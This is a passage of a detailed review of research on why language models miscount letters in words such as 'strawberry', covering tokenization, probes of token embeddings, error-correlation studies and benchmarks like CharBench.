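*How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, a blog post (10 August 2024), reproduces a ChatGPT conversation from a viral Mastodon post. The user asks how many r's are in "strawberry", and ChatGPT answers two. Asked whether it is sure, it answers yes. After a gap in the transcript, the user tells it to count "straw" and "berry" separately. ChatGPT counts one r in the first and two in the second and adds them to get three, but then answers that the combined word still has only two.

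This is difficult to explain as missing letters or bad arithmetic, since ChatGPT gave the right count for both parts and added them correctly. It seems instead to have associated "two" with the whole word and kept that answer despite the evidence against it, which fits the common-answer version best. The answer may come from text about spelling, since people who ask whether "strawberry" has one r or two usually mean the end of the word, and the reply would be "two". Nobody has shown that ChatGPT's answer came from such text.

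The conversation doesn't rule out patchy learning of spellings, however. The tokens ChatGPT received for "strawberry" may differ from those for "straw" and "berry" as separate words. If it was running GPT-4o, "strawberry" with a space before it was a single token. A model can learn the letters in "berry" without learning the letters in that token. The final "two" would still be odd, because the correct total was already in the conversation.

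ChatGPT had also already said "two" at least twice. A language model predicts text that fits what came before, so it was likely to repeat a confident earlier answer whatever caused the first mistake. The transcript doesn't identify the model, part of the conversation is missing, and people shared it because it was absurd. The blogger, who blamed tokenization, reproduced only the first wrong answer, using GPT-4o. A proper test would use many compound words and ask about the parts and the whole in separate conversations, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

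### Why success with chain of thought settles little

Suppose a model miscounts the r's in a word when it answers at once, but counts them correctly after writing the word out letter by letter. The improvement fits the tokenization explanation, because the model then has the letters as separate tokens. The computation explanation also predicts it, because each token the model writes brings another pass through every layer.

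Zhang and colleagues varied tokenization and computation separately. They gave GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, random strings of a's and b's, either joined together or with each letter as its own token. The model either answered at once or kept a written count as it went. The table shows how often it counted the a's correctly.

| Length of string | Joined, at once | Joined, written count | Separate, at once | Separate, written count |
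|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters | 30% | 46% | 51% | 97% |
| 20–30 letters | 15% | 9% | 16% | 82% |
| 30–40 letters | 6% | 2% | 8% | 56% |

For strings of 20 to 30 letters, separating the letters made almost no difference by itself, and a written count alone lowered accuracy. Together they raised accuracy from 15% to 82%. For b's, separation alone raised accuracy from 14% to 30%, but the large gain again required both. So GPT-4o mini had two problems with these strings, and someone comparing only the first and last columns could have attributed the whole improvement to either one. Ordinary words are shorter and contain more familiar tokens, so the relative importance of the two problems may be different for them.

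Extra steps were enough for some models to count list items accurately. When Ait Hou and colleagues made Qwen 2.5-32B, Gemma 2-27B and OLMo 2-32B list the items before giving a number, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%. The items were already in the prompt, so writing them out added no information about the input.

A failure with chain of thought can be more informative than a success. If a model leaves out an r while spelling "strawberry" and then correctly counts the two it wrote, the error is in the spelling. If it writes all ten letters correctly and still answers "two", the error came after the spelling, as it did when ChatGPT's voice mode miscounted "seventeen".

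## How much of a token's spelling its embedding carries

A token's embedding is the model's first representation of that token, and it is the same in every text. If models had no access to spelling because their input contains no letters, nobody should be able to tell from the embedding of "berry" that the token contains a y. Researchers have tested this since at least 2021 by training probes on embeddings. Some conclude that embeddings carry a surprising amount of spelling and others that they carry little, mostly because their probes had to predict different things.

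### Which letters a token contains

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained 26 probes for each model, one per letter. The probe for r takes a token's embedding and predicts whether the token contains an r. Half the tokens in its data contained one, so guessing would be right about half the time. Each probe was trained on about 80% of the tokens and tested on the rest. They kept all forms of a word on the same side of this split, because training on "diver" would make "diving" unfairly easy to classify. They also trained probes on random vectors instead of embeddings, and these scored close to 50.

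For GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, F1 scores ranged from 83 for the hardest letters to about 94 for the easiest. An F1 score falls both when a probe detects a letter that is absent and when it misses one that is present. Vowels were hard, and rare letters such as j, q and z were easy. Kaushal and Mahowald report an average of 93.7 for GPT-J, which is too high to be the mean of scores in this range. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, traced the discrepancy to the letter z, whose scores match the reported averages. In their own version of the test, which covers all letters, probes were right 88.0% of the time for GPT-J and, among older and smaller models, 79.4% for GPT-2 and 69.1% for BERT.

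Even these figures overstate how much spelling the embeddings carry, because a longer token is more likely to contain any given letter and a probe can again use length as a shortcut. Sato and Sasano removed this shortcut by using the same mix of lengths for tokens with the letter and tokens without it. Accuracy fell to 84.0% for GPT-J, 75.5% for GPT-2 and 67.1% for BERT.

The finding extends beyond English and the Latin alphabet. In Multilingual BART, a translation model, Kaushal and Mahowald got average scores of 81 for Latin and Cyrillic letters, 79 for Devanagari and 76 for Arabic. They couldn't keep related word forms apart in this experiment, so the scores may be somewhat high. They also tested whether a probe can tell that one token's text occurs inside another's, as "ome" does in "some". GPT-J's embeddings scored 86.6, but random vectors scored 70.0 because some chunks, such as "en",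 occur in so many words that "yes" is usually a good guess.

Larger models did better in these comparisons, but size may not be the reason. RoBERTa scored higher than BERT at about the same size, and Kaushal and Mahowald suspect that RoBERTa's tokenizer helped. Acharya and colleagues tested 16 newer models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that larger models did not reliably carry more letter information at a word's own tokens.

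### Whole spellings and single positions

A probe for letter presence should give the same answers for "stop", "spot" and "tops", which contain the same letters. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) tests a harder task, spelling the whole token in order. Its probe is a small language model that receives one embedding and writes out the token letter by letter. The probe was trained on 32,000 tokens and tested on 1,000 others, with results averaged over ten such splits. It spelled 31.8% of the test tokens perfectly from the embeddings of RoBERTa-Large (2019), 32.9% from those of GPT-2 Medium (2019), and none from random vectors.

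About half of this success depended on related tokens. A probe that has learned to spell "dog" can easily spell "dogs" if the two embeddings are similar. When Itzhak and Levy removed close neighbours and forms of the same word from the training data, the scores fell to 17.7% for RoBERTa-Large and 16.5% for GPT-2 Medium. Many of the errors were near misses, such as "Redd" for "Reed", "Stamb" for "Stab" and "Cravital" for "Catholic", although the probe also wrote "wive" for "find". "Redd" has the right set of letters but doubles the wrong one, and this kind of mistake would make a letter count wrong.

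Itzhak and Levy have some evidence that the probe was strong enough to read spellings that were there. They trained a set of embeddings specifically to carry spelling, and a new probe then spelled 93.5% of held-out tokens correctly. A vector of that size therefore has room for a spelling, and the probe can read one stored in a suitable form. Ordinary training evidently doesn't store spellings this way for most tokens.

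But a model can receive the letters and still score low. CharacterBERT builds each word's embedding from its characters. When related words were removed from the probe's training data, the probe spelled only 12.9% of words completely correctly from CharacterBERT's embeddings, slightly more than the 9.9% for RoBERTa-Base, which takes tokens as input.

Itzhak and Levy also trained RoBERTa-Large starting from the specially trained embeddings. After 1,000 steps, its error on held-out text was almost the same as that of an ordinary RoBERTa-Large. They suggest that models can learn all the spelling they need by themselves. This may be true of predicting missing words, the training task, but it doesn't follow for counting letters. Rabe and colleagues, who build spelling into embeddings in a different way, report consistent gains on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection to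 spelling.

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) trained separate probes to identify the letter at each of a token's first five positions, choosing among 26 letters. All the tokens were lower-case, had at least five letters, and began a word. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, three models from 2024, the probe identified the first letter more than 80% of the time and did worse at each position after that. They headed this part of the paper "Embeddings do not Know Characters".

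Hiraoka and Inui conclude that embeddings don't contain a token's full spelling. Their results do suggest that embeddings contain some information about letters, since guessing among 26 letters would rarely reach the probes' 80% accuracy. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of the same kind of tokens without a mistake after seeing three examples, so later layers must supply much of what the probes couldn't find. Hiraoka and Inui split their tokens at random, so related words like "nation" and "national", which share their first five letters, could appear on both sides of the split. The probes would probably have done worse on tokens unrelated to those they were trained on.

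"Embeddings know characters" and "embeddings do not know characters" are therefore compatible, because the studies tested different properties:

| Property to predict | Models | Accuracy on unseen tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a given letter occurs | GPT-J | 84%, against 50% from guessing |
| First letter of a long token | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Over 80% |
| Second to fifth letter of a long token | The same three | Lower at each position |
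| Full spelling | GPT-2 Medium | 33%, or 17% without related tokens in training |

Counting letters requires knowing how many times a letter occurs in a token, which the table doesn't cover. *SubTokenTest* (2026) describes probes for letter counts in Qwen 2.5 7B that did poorly at the embedding layer. But the probes read only the last token of each sequence, and the embedding of a last token such as "berry" can't contain the letters of the tokens before it. Acharya and colleagues probed for the number of distinct letters in a word. At the word's own tokens, the probe was only 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than always giving the most common answer. None of these studies shows that a single embedding carries the number of r's in its token.

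A model could do very well on every test of which letters a token contains and still miscount the r's in "strawberry". Suppose GPT-4 could detect which letters occur in each token but not how often. It would count one r in "str", none in "aw" and one in "berry", and answer "two". Nobody has shown that GPT-4 made its mistake this way, and ChatGPT gave the right count for "berry" when a user asked about it separately.

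### How spelling gets into an embedding

Training adjusts embeddings to improve the model's predictions of text, so they can pick up spelling only through its connection with something that helps prediction, such as grammar. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do. The tokens that Kaushal and Mahowald's probe for y classified most confidently included " selectively", " subtly" and " mechanically", so it may have been detecting adverbs. To test how well grammar alone could predict spelling, they trained probes on each token's likely part of speech and whether it was a name. These probes averaged 52 or 61, depending on the software that supplied the information, well below the scores for GPT-J's embeddings.

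Kaushal and Mahowald also point to the many ways a tokenizer splits the same word. GPT-J's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole after a space but otherwise splits it into "d" and "ictionary". The misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". A model could learn separately that each of these sequences means the same thing, but learning the letters in each token would cover them all, including splits it has never seen. They estimate that a long word and its variants appear in over 200 different splits in a large collection of text.

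One test of this idea used simple word vectors learned from neighbouring words. Probes on these vectors scored 63.2 with GPT-J's normal tokenizer. The score rose to 66.0 when 5% of the words were split at random instead, but dropped to 62.3 when half of them were. The differences are small, and it is unclear whether they carry over to large language models.

Sato and Sasano tried to separate the sources more thoroughly. They trained nanoGPT, a small 12-layer model, on web text and varied the text, the tokenizer or how they split tokens between training and testing the probe. With ordinary text and BPE, the letter-presence probe reached 66.7%. With whole words instead of subword tokens, it reached 61.2%. In one version of the text, they replaced each occurrence of every letter at random, so "she" could become "xwe" one time and "dmj" the next. This removed all information about English spelling,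 and the probe scored 50.0% on the whole-word model but still reached 58.2% on the BPE model.

The merge rules explain this. In the small vocabulary built from "raw", "straw", "rat" and "stop", BPE merged r and a first, so an r directly before an a always ends up in the same token as that a. Within a word, then, no token ending in r can come directly before a token beginning with a. A model that learns which tokens follow which therefore also learns something about their letters, even if the text is gibberish.

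English spelling provides similar clues. If one token ends in q, the next probably begins with u. To isolate this effect, Sato and Sasano cut words into fixed chunks of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". Every chunk after the first follows letters that limit what it can contain. The probe did no better than chance on first chunks but was right about 80% of the time on later ones.

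The table sets out their main comparisons.

| Source of letter information | Comparison | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Merge rules, random letters | Tokens in their original order, against tokens replaced at random | 62.4% and 50.1% |
| Merge rules, English | Short BPE tokens at the start of words, against three-letter chunks there | 75.3% and 50.1% |
| English spelling patterns | Three-letter chunks later in a word, against those at the start | 80.3% and 50.1% |
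| Links between letter pairs and meaning | Ordinary test, against a test where the letter has neighbours not seen in training | 61.2% and 57.3–57.8% |
| Grammatical endings | Ordinary text, against text without inflections such as "-ed" | 61.2% and 58.2% |
| All common word endings | Ordinary text, against text also without endings such as "-ly" | 61.2% and 57.3% |

Words like "slip", "slide" and "slope" tend to have related meanings. This letter-pair effect and grammar are each worth 3 to 4 points, while merge rules and spelling patterns appear to matter much more. The sizes aren't strictly comparable, though. BPE's 25-point advantage at the start of words may not be due to merge rules alone, since BPE tokens are more likely than arbitrary chunks to be short words or prefixes with a meaning of their own. The description of the grammar experiment mentions a BPE tokenizer, but the 61.2% baseline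 belongs to the whole-word model. If the comparison mixes the two, it understates the effect of grammar.

Sato and Sasano also acknowledge that they couldn't exclude word lists and spelling rules in the training text, and that larger models may rely on different clues. Even so, their results complicate the idea that tokenization hides letters. The tokenizer removes the letters from the input, but where it splits words still provides some information about them, and a model trained only on unsplit words learned less about their letters.

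### Control tasks and unseen tokens

A probe's score can also reflect what the probe learned by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. Their probes read vectors from ELMo, an earlier language model, and labelled each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. These labels have no connection with language, and a probe can get them right only by memorizing them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

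$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could have memorized nearly all the answers.

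Memorization helps a probe only with words that appear in both training and testing. A probe can't predict random labels for tokens it has never seen, so its accuracy on the control task has to be at chance. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a related criticism, that the best model for a control task memorizes the labels and guesses the most common one for new words. The letter-presence and spelling probes were tested on new tokens, so this control would have added little. Their results were more vulnerable to token length and related word forms, which random labels don't control for.

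Acharya and colleagues didn't run a control task with random labels, though it would be more useful in their study because they kept test words out of training but not the tokens inside them. "Strawberry" and "cranberry" can share the token "berry", so a probe that has memorized the last letter of "berry" from one word can give the right answer for the other. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the last-letter information they found in embeddings.

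### Decoding a letter and using it

*Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J*, a post by MW and JB on the forum LessWrong, provides the best evidence that a model uses the letter information in its embeddings. For each letter, MW and JB trained a linear probe to recognize tokens that begin with it. The probe's weights form a vector, which can be treated as a direction in the embedding space. To predict a token's first letter, they picked the letter whose direction was most similar to the token's embedding. This worked for 98.7% of tokens, while GPT-J answered correctly for 96.7% when asked for the first letter.

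The 98.7% is probably too generous, because MW and JB scored the method on all 46,893 tokens, including those they had used for training. It is also hard to square with Hiraoka and Inui, who reported that linear probes couldn't extract letters from the embeddings of their four models. The models, tokens and test designs all differed, and nobody has run the two methods side by side. But MW and JB could do more with a linear probe than measure its accuracy, because it gave them a direction along which to change an embedding. If $x$ is the embedding and $w$ the direction for the token's first letter, they replaced $x$ with

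$$x_k = x - k\,\frac{x \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

At $k = 1$ this removes the part of the embedding that lies along $w$, and at $k = 2$ it reverses that part. Removal had little effect, and GPT-J still named the right first letter about 94.5% of the time. Reversal raised its error rate to about 25%. With larger values of $k$, GPT-J got most tokens wrong, and its first wrong answer was usually another letter of the same token. For "contact", however, it still gave the right letter at $k = 29$.

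The reverse experiment is more convincing, because damage to an embedding could cause many kinds of errors. MW and JB took 100 tokens and added the direction for some other letter, trying three letters for each token. GPT-J named the added letter in 94% of the trials, and in 98% after they adjusted for differences in the length of the directions. It often still defined the word correctly. For instance, when they reversed the component of the "hatred" embedding along the direction for h, GPT-J said the word began with an a but described it as a strong feeling of dislike. Such specific changes are hard to explain unless GPT-J uses these directions to identify first letters. It must also use something else, since misleading GPT-J took a change about four times as large as misleading the probes did.

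When MW and JB asked GPT-J whether a token contains a given letter, it tended to answer yes to everything and did little better than guessing. Probes can answer that question from GPT-J's embeddings most of the time, and GPT-J often spelled the tokens correctly when it could write one letter at a time. MW and JB suspect that it needed several steps to work out the answer. A model may therefore fail to answer a direct question about a property even when probes score highly on it.

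A failed probe also doesn't show that the model can't spell the tokens. If a model's embeddings were random vectors, all different, a probe trained on some tokens would have no basis for spelling the others, because one token's vector would carry no information about another token's letters. Yet the model's layers could store a separate entry for every token and spell each one perfectly. Testing a probe on unseen tokens detects only regular structure that carries over from some embeddings to the rest, so it misses spellings that the model has memorized one by one.

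Amber, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, may come close to this. Hiraoka and Inui's probes did poorly on its embeddings even for the first letter, but Amber named the first letter correctly more than 94% of the time when spelling tokens out. The probes had only 6,130 Amber tokens to work with, compared with about 19,000 to 48,000 for the other models. Hiraoka and Inui doubt that this explains the low score, because the same kind of probe did reasonably well on Amber's later layers. That argument isn't conclusive, because by those layers the model is preparing to write the letter, which may be easier to detect with few examples. Either way, Amber had access to first letters that the probes couldn't find.

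### What the results rule out

In the open models that researchers have probed, token embeddings carry information about spelling, so the claim that letters are absent and the models therefore can't know them is wrong. Probes recovered letters from the embeddings of tokens left out of the probes' training, and did better than with random vectors. Better controls lowered the scores, but not to chance. In GPT-J, changing the letter information in an embedding also changed the model's answer. Outsiders can't inspect the embeddings of closed models such as GPT-4o, so the result doesn't extend directly to them, although they receive tokens in the same way.

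The results fit much better with the claim that models learn spelling unevenly. Embeddings carry some of a token's letters but rarely all of them, and the letters of long tokens are harder to recover than those of short ones. In nanoGPT, the letter-presence probe reached 80.4% accuracy on tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% on those with seven or more. Accuracy rose during training, from 61.4% at Sato and Sasano's first measurement to 66.7% at the end.

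If models learn spelling patchily, they should also do better on common tokens than on rare ones, but the evidence conflicts. Itzhak and Levy recovered more spelling from frequent tokens in RoBERTa-Large, while Kaushal and Mahowald found that rare tokens were, if anything, slightly easier in GPT-J. Frequent tokens also tend to be short, which makes the effects of frequency and length hard to separate. The embeddings of some rare tokens may still encode spelling unreliably, but low frequency alone is a poor way to identify those tokens.

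Embedding probes can't test whether models have trouble combining letters across tokens, because each embedding belongs to a single token. They also give only limited support to the view that errors arise in later computation. That view requires the relevant information to be available somewhere in the network, and these probes have not found that embeddings encode how many times a letter occurs. The model's own spelling is better evidence of whether it has the letters, because it also reflects anything the layers have memorized.

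## Do errors follow the way words are split?

If the way a tokenizer splits words causes character-level errors, error rates should vary with the split. Words made of many tokens might be harder than words made of one, or letters in long tokens might be harder to locate than letters in short ones. Researchers can look for these patterns in any model whose tokenizer is public, without access to its internal vectors. The two largest studies found that token boundaries have little to do with miscounting. The more recent one also found that mistakes about a letter's position are more common in long tokens.

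### Repeated letters matter more than tokens

In December 2024, Fu and colleagues tested how well eight models counted the letters in 10,000 words. GPT-4o did best but got at least one count wrong in 17% of the words. They drew the words at random from a list of about a third of a million found on the web, and their prompt included "strawberry" with its correct counts as an example. They then computed rank correlations between errors and properties of the words. A positive value means models more often miscounted words with more of the property, and a value near zero means the property made no consistent difference.

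| Property of the word | GPT-4o | Range over eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters (letters minus distinct letters) | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.72 |
| The same, only for letters found in several tokens | 0.44 | 0.37 to 0.62 |
| Number of letters | 0.44 | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of tokens | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Average frequency of its tokens | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Frequency of the word | −0.05 | −0.05 to 0.02 |

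Some of the correlation between errors and word length comes from the scoring, which marks a word wrong if the model miscounts any of its letters. A model that miscounts 2% of letters regardless of the word would fail on about 10% of words with five distinct letters and 18% of words with ten. Because longer words tend to have more tokens, the scoring also raises the correlation between errors and token count.

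The effect of how many times a letter occurs is more robust, because Fu and colleagues also scored letters one at a time. Error rates rose sharply when a letter occurred more than once. Most wrong answers were too high for letters that occurred once and too low for letters that occurred two or three times. Most of the models rarely reported letters that weren't in the word. Mixtral-8x7B did so more often, and for letters that occurred once, it answered zero more often than it overcounted. In general, the models correctly identified which letters a word contained but miscounted how many there were.

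Repetition may also explain why nearly all the models made more errors on common letters, since a common letter is more likely to occur twice in a word. But it is probably not the full explanation. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with strings of 80 to 100 letters, drawn evenly from four letters, so that common and rare letters repeated about equally often. Accuracy was still 6% to 12% higher for the rare letters.

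Fu and colleagues tested tokenization most directly with letters that occur exactly twice in a word. They compared letters with both occurrences in one token, like the r's in "berry", with letters whose occurrences fell in two tokens, and found similar error rates. If models had trouble adding counts across tokens, they should have done worse when the occurrences were in different tokens. If they had trouble detecting that a token contains a letter twice, they should have done worse when both were in the same token. Neither problem seems to dominate, though both could exist at about the same strength. A model that only detects whether a letter is present would also produce this result, because it would answer "1" in both cases.

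The two groups of words probably differ in other ways, which weakens the comparison. Two occurrences of a letter within one token are often next to each other, as in "berry", while occurrences in different tokens are usually further apart. Fu and colleagues didn't match the words for this distance or for length.

### Long tokens and letter positions

Uzan and Pinter released CharBench in August 2025 and later published it at AAAI, an AI conference. They took 175,000 strings from the MiniPile text collection and balanced them by length. Models had to count a character, count the distinct characters in a string, and locate a character's first or last occurrence (the position tasks). The seven models, all with public tokenizers, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1-405B, Llama 3.3-70B and Mistral-7B. The models had to answer with only a number, so they couldn't spell the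 string out first.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven models, followed by the average correlation between correct answers and each property. A negative correlation means models did worse as the property increased.

| | Count a character | Count distinct characters | First occurrence | Last occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 48% | 44% | 32% |
| Length of the string | −0.21 | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
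| Size of the correct answer | −0.31 | −0.23 | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Characters per token | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Length of the token containing the character | – | – | −0.23 | −0.15 |

GPT-4o's accuracy at counting a character had a correlation of −0.10 with string length. That looks weak, but given the model's overall accuracy of 89%, it works out to a noticeable drop of about 9 percentage points between strings of 4 and 10 characters. Accuracy had practically no correlation with the number of tokens (0.01) and a correlation of −0.34 with the correct count. Like Fu and colleagues, Uzan and Pinter found that how many times the character appears matters much more for counting than the number of tokens.

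In the position tasks, by contrast, GPT-4o's accuracy was most closely related to the length of the token containing the character, with a correlation of about −0.25 in both tasks. Uzan and Pinter describe this as the strongest correlation for position tasks in general, but it was the strongest in only 4 of the 14 combinations of model and task. The weaker models may have been guessing. When asked for a last occurrence, models tended to give positions too far to the right. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3-70B were much more accurate when the character was near the end, which could hide any effect of the tokens. The three models that did best on the position tasks, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, all had correlations with token length between −0.24 and −0.32.

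String length alone is unlikely to explain the result for GPT-4o, even though long tokens are more common in long strings. If it did, token length should be the weaker predictor, but GPT-4o's correlations with string length were −0.14 and −0.18, closer to zero than those with token length.

It also makes sense that token length would matter for positions. Suppose a tokenizer splits "cinnamon" into "cinn" and "amon". The last n has index 3 within "amon", and four letters come before that token, so its index in the word is 7. In general, if a letter has index $o$ within token $t_i$, and $|t_j|$ is the number of letters in token $t_j$, its index in the word is

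$$p = o + \sum_{j<i} |t_j|$$

To find a letter's position in a word, a model needs the length of every earlier token and the order of the letters in the token containing that letter. Counting n's requires only the number of n's in each token. Models seem to make more errors on letters further into a token. When Hiraoka and Inui asked models to spell out single tokens, every model got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell steadily at later positions, though it stayed above 70% up to the fifth letter.

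CharBench is the best support for the view that the cause depends on the task: tokenization causes many of the errors about positions, while miscounting has more to do with the counting itself. Uzan and Pinter present this view as a new perspective on a literature that treats tokenization as either crucial or insignificant. But it doesn't resolve the disagreement over counting, because Zhang and colleagues blamed tokenization for errors on a counting task.

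A single cause could also produce both patterns. If a model had learned which letters its tokens contain, but not their order or number, it would count letters correctly when they occur once, miscount many that repeat, and do badly on positions. All these errors would come from incomplete knowledge of spelling, even if only the position errors varied with token length. Finding a position can also require counting up to 9, while most letters occur only once or twice in a word, so even a model that read single letters might do worse at finding positions than at counting letters.

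Uzan and Pinter also checked whether different models failed on the same questions. The overlap was negligible for counting but substantial in most pairs of models for last occurrences. High error rates produce overlap even if position errors have no common cause. GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B got 79% and 84% of the last-occurrence questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would still fail on 69% of the questions that at least one got wrong.

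### Separating tokens from word length

Studies that don't separate the number of tokens from word length can make tokenization look more important than it is.

In Larni and colleagues' test of string length, models answering without thinking scored 97.7% on one-token English words but 46.2% on words with six or more tokens. With thinking, accuracy fell from 100% to 75%. Larni and colleagues attribute the decline to tokenization, but words with six or more tokens are nearly always long, so models also have to count higher. They also cite individual errors, such as Gemma4-31B answering 11 instead of 10 for the number of letters in "undeclared", which it received as "unde", "cl" and "ared". But most English words contain tokens of several letters, and models count the letters in many of those words correctly.

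Larni and colleagues' comparison with random strings is more informative because the strings had the same lengths as the words. The strings needed more tokens, averaging 1.9 letters per token against 3.2 for the English words, but models usually did better on them. After four examples, Qwen3.5-9B gave the right length for 97% of random strings and 79% of words, although the smaller Qwen3.5-2B did worse on the strings, at 64% against 75.5%. Across all the tasks, random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a statistically significant difference.

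This is evidence against the idea that more tokens cause more errors, as was Ait Hou and colleagues' finding that random strings were easier to count in lists. It fits the idea that long tokens obscure their letters. However, random strings also lack meaning and familiar word parts, so models may process them differently.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta and colleagues) reports that letter-counting accuracy fell as words split into more tokens. But the study's Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to nearly everything, so they were right mainly when the answer was 1. Words with fewer tokens tend to be shorter, and letters repeat less often in shorter words, so accuracy could have fallen with the number of tokens even if the models weren't counting. The correct answers were evenly split between 1, 2 and 3 overall, but not necessarily among words with the same number of tokens.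 The models also did worse on vowels than on consonants, perhaps because vowels repeat more often.

A partial correlation can separate token count from word length because it estimates how two quantities are related when a third is held fixed. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used this method on the New York Times Spelling Bee, where players make words from seven given letters and must include one particular letter in every word. They gave models 58 puzzles with 2,007 different words to find. For the Qwen3 models, success in finding a word had a partial correlation of −0.40 with its length and −0.004 with its number of tokens.

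They also compared words of equal length. Models found 30.7% of one-token four-letter words and 29.7% of two-token ones. The gap was largest for five-letter words, at 27.1% and 21.9%. Some of the remaining difference may be due to familiarity, because common words are more likely to have their own token. Finding words is also a different task from counting letters.

The same method gives a rough idea of what Fu and colleagues would have found if they had held length fixed. Let $r_{et}$ be the correlation of errors with tokens, $r_{el}$ that of errors with letters, and $r_{tl}$ that of tokens with letters. The partial correlation between errors and tokens is

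$$r_{et \cdot l} = \frac{r_{et} - r_{el}\, r_{tl}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{el}^2)(1 - r_{tl}^2)}}$$

Fu and colleagues don't report $r_{tl}$, but it was 0.47 for Tuck and Verma's words. With that value, GPT-4o's correlation of 0.19 between errors and tokens becomes −0.02, and the correlations for all eight models lie between −0.07 and 0.03. These numbers are approximate because the two studies used different words and tokenizers, but they suggest that word length could explain the entire correlation between miscounting and the number of tokens.

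### What weak correlations leave open

The counting results are evidence against the claim that models have trouble combining letters across tokens. Splitting a word into more tokens doesn't seem to make counting harder after controlling for word length, and neither does having the counted letter appear in two tokens instead of one.

However, the results are much less informative about whether models learn their tokens' spellings incompletely. Every word in these tests reached the models as tokens, including the words that were a single token, so comparing one-token words with three-token words can't detect a problem that affects all tokens.

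Frequency is more relevant here, because a model has more opportunities to learn the spelling of common tokens. Fu and colleagues found a negative correlation between token frequency and errors for all eight models, so words with rarer tokens had slightly more errors. They conclude that frequency has no effect, but with 10,000 words, correlations between −0.08 and −0.15 are unlikely to be due to chance, although differences in word length could be responsible.

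Average frequency is also a poor measure of how well a model has learned a word's tokens. Some tokens are thousands of times more common than others, so the average mostly reflects the most common token in the word and can hide a rare, poorly learned one. A more direct test would be to check whether errors recur in words that share a token. Fu and colleagues have published their results, so other researchers could run this test.

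These studies also do not rule out that models fall back on common answers, which Fu and colleagues list as one of three possible causes of the errors.

### What a matched comparison would hold fixed

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proposes a counting test that combines real words with invented ones, balances word lengths and correct counts, and records the exact tokens each model receives. Boman reports no results from such a test. To find out whether token boundaries affect counting, researchers would need pairs of words that differ in their tokens but match in other respects:

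- the number of letters in the word
- the letter to count and how often it occurs
- the positions of its occurrences, including whether they are next to each other
- how common the word is
- the wording of the prompt and whatever comes directly before the word, since a space or quotation mark can change the tokens

For questions about position, the letter should have the same index in both words but be in a longer token in one of them. If models still made more errors when the token was longer, this would be much stronger evidence for Uzan and Pinter's interpretation than their correlations are.

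To test whether incomplete learning of tokens' spellings causes the errors, researchers could first ask a model for the letter counts of single tokens, then compare words made only of tokens it gets right with matched words that contain one it gets wrong. If incomplete learning is the cause, errors should be concentrated in the second group. If they are about as common in both groups, the problem more likely lies in adding the counts or producing the answer.

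Among ordinary words, it would be hard to find pairs that match in length and familiarity but differ in number of tokens, because byte-pair encoding gives common words fewer tokens than rare words of the same length. Invented words are all equally unfamiliar as wholes, but their parts can still be more or less familiar. Giving a model the same word split in two different ways would remove all differences between words.

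## Feeding the same text to the same model letter by letter

A model's vocabulary normally contains single letters as well as longer chunks, so researchers can give it the same word with different token boundaries and leave its weights unchanged. In the small vocabulary built from "raw", "straw", "rat" and "stop", byte-pair encoding always turns "straw" into "st" and "raw". But the same vocabulary also allows s · t · raw, for example, or s · t · r · a · w. With two ways to build "st" and three ways to build "raw", the word has six valid tokenizations, five of them non-canonical. In general, the valid tokenizations of a text $x$ are

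$$\mathcal{T}(x) = \{\, t \in V^* : \text{decode}(t) = x \,\}$$

where $V^*$ contains every possible sequence of tokens from the vocabulary, and decoding joins a sequence back into text. The number of valid tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

If models miscount letters only because the letters are missing from their input, they should count more accurately when each letter is its own token. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 tested this on counting tasks. One found no gain, one found gains of over 60 percentage points, and one found a gain of 7 points. Differences between their methods explain much of the disagreement.

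### No gain on English words

In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma asked nine models from 2024 how many times a letter occurs in a word, using 500 English words. GPT-4o answered 82.4% of the questions correctly. The eight open models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, scored between 27% and 61%.

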